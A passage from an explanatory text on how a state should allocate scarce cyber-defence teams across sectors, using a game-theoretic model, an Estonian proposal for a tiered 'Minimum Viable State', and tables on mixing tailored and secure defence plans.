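The number of campaigns is also a poor measure of capacity, because a campaign might occupy three people for a month or three hundred for a year. An analyst could not work out from the count that the rival has nine teams.

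Hagen recommends keeping the same basic protection for every organisation and adding a thin layer fitted to the attackers each sector faces. Hagen says the evidence points to better results from such tailoring, but the data cover only attackers, targets, methods and who discovered each attack. Without information on how well any organisation was defended, the data cannot show that tailored defences did better.

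Chowdhury and colleagues needed both sides' amounts in every box and every round to test Roberson's predictions. A government can privately collect some of this data, since it knows its own rosters and its teams can log the attacks they stop. If attacks keep arriving at the same groups whether or not they succeed, the state has evidence of habit in the attacker's choices, which public reports could never supply.

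### Estonia's list of what must not fail

Governments rarely explain how they divide their defences, but a group of Estonian officials, company experts and academics has published a detailed proposal. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) argue that AI has made attacks so cheap that most countries are now the smaller force. They propose that a state name in law a short list of functions it cannot lose even for an hour, which they call the Minimum Viable State. The state would defend these to a higher standard and accept that others may fail for a while.

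Their three tiers cut across the victim groups in the running example:

| Victim group | Must be back within minutes | Can run degraded for hours or days | Basic protection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Hospital and emergency-line systems | Other health services | |
| Banks | Core payments and settlement | Large banks' other services | |
| Energy firms | Control of the electricity grid | Energy firms' other systems | |
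| Local government | | | Back offices |
| Small firms | | | All systems |

An analyst who adopted the tiers would have eight contests instead of five, and their values would be very unequal. The grid's control systems would count for far more than an energy company's billing department.

In both the game and the proposal by Raieste and colleagues, a weaker defender should not spread itself evenly. In the game, the state chooses what to neglect by drawing lots in secret, whereas Raieste and colleagues want parliament to decide once and would let the state publish the categories.

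Much of this disagreement disappears once the groups have different values. If a function matters enough, the state should defend it most weeks, and drawing lots mainly affects the less important ones. Publishing the list does little harm, provided the weekly draw stays secret. But permanently neglecting the same groups lets the attacker take them with almost no effort and send the rest of its forces to the top tier. Raieste and colleagues reduce this danger by requiring basic security controls from every regulated organisation, which works like the head start that a bank's own staff provide.

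The game also supports their demand for a short list. If every function on the list must survive, the weakest-link result applies, and each function a minister adds for political reasons lowers the chance that all of them survive.

Moving teams around cannot save the most important function if the state is the smaller force. Suppose the hospitals are worth 11 points and the other four groups 1 point each, and that nine defence teams face 15 attack teams. The rival can send ten teams to the hospitals every week and always win there, so the state loses at least 11 of the 15 points. Now suppose the hospitals have rehearsed working on paper and through a backup system, so that the state loses only 2 points if they are breached. Even if every group were breached, the state would lose 6 points, so the advice on fallbacks matters more than the tier list. Raieste and colleagues insist that a state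 should run each fallback on a published schedule, because an untested one may not work.

In 2017, a flaw in the chips of Estonia's identity cards forced the government to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 of them. The country kept working because people could fall back on other ways to prove who they were.

Raieste and colleagues propose a single national response team that every ministry can call on, but they give no rule for dividing the team's people when several ministries need them at once. This is the allocation problem that opened the running example, and the game can supply a rule. A state could use the tiers to set the group values and the basic controls, and use a secret mixed strategy to assign the pooled teams.

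### Using intelligence without giving up the guarantee

Suppose an agency believes that its rival always sends five teams to the hospitals and four to the banks. The agency can tailor its reply to that belief by sending 6-5-2-1-1, which loses no groups if the belief is right. If the rival finds out, it can send 0-0-5-2-2 and take the last three groups.

The state does not have to choose between this reply and the secure plan, which gives each group 1, 3 or 5 teams with equal probability. It can draw lots between the two each week, with any weight it likes on the tailored plan:

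| Weight on the tailored plan | Groups lost if the rival always plays 5-4-0-0-0 | Groups lost if the rival plays its equilibrium strategy | Groups lost if the rival knows the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| 25% | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The middle column never changes because the rival's equilibrium strategy leaves the defender indifferent between all plans that put one to six teams on every group. The other two columns move by equal amounts in opposite directions. In this example, tailoring therefore improves the defender's average result whenever the rival is more likely to be repeating itself than to have worked out the plan. For a different tailored plan, the last column comes from the best-reply test, and the gains and losses may be less evenly balanced.

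The weight should also depend on how much loss the state could bear. A government that could cope with losing 1.65 groups on average but not 2.25 should stay near 10%, however confident its analysts are. Hagen's thin extra layer on top of common protection applies the same idea, as does the same paper's advice to confirm a finding with several sources before moving resources.

The evidence on real attackers supports giving at most a small weight to tailored defences. Attackers may prefer a sector, but that is much weaker than following a fixed plan. Even North Korea, known for stealing money, aimed only about a quarter of its recorded campaigns at finance. The experiments also suggest that an opponent who meets the same defender repeatedly becomes harder to predict. A state that starts to win by tailoring its defences should therefore expect the rival to change, and should reduce the weight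 as soon as it sees attacks arriving in new places.
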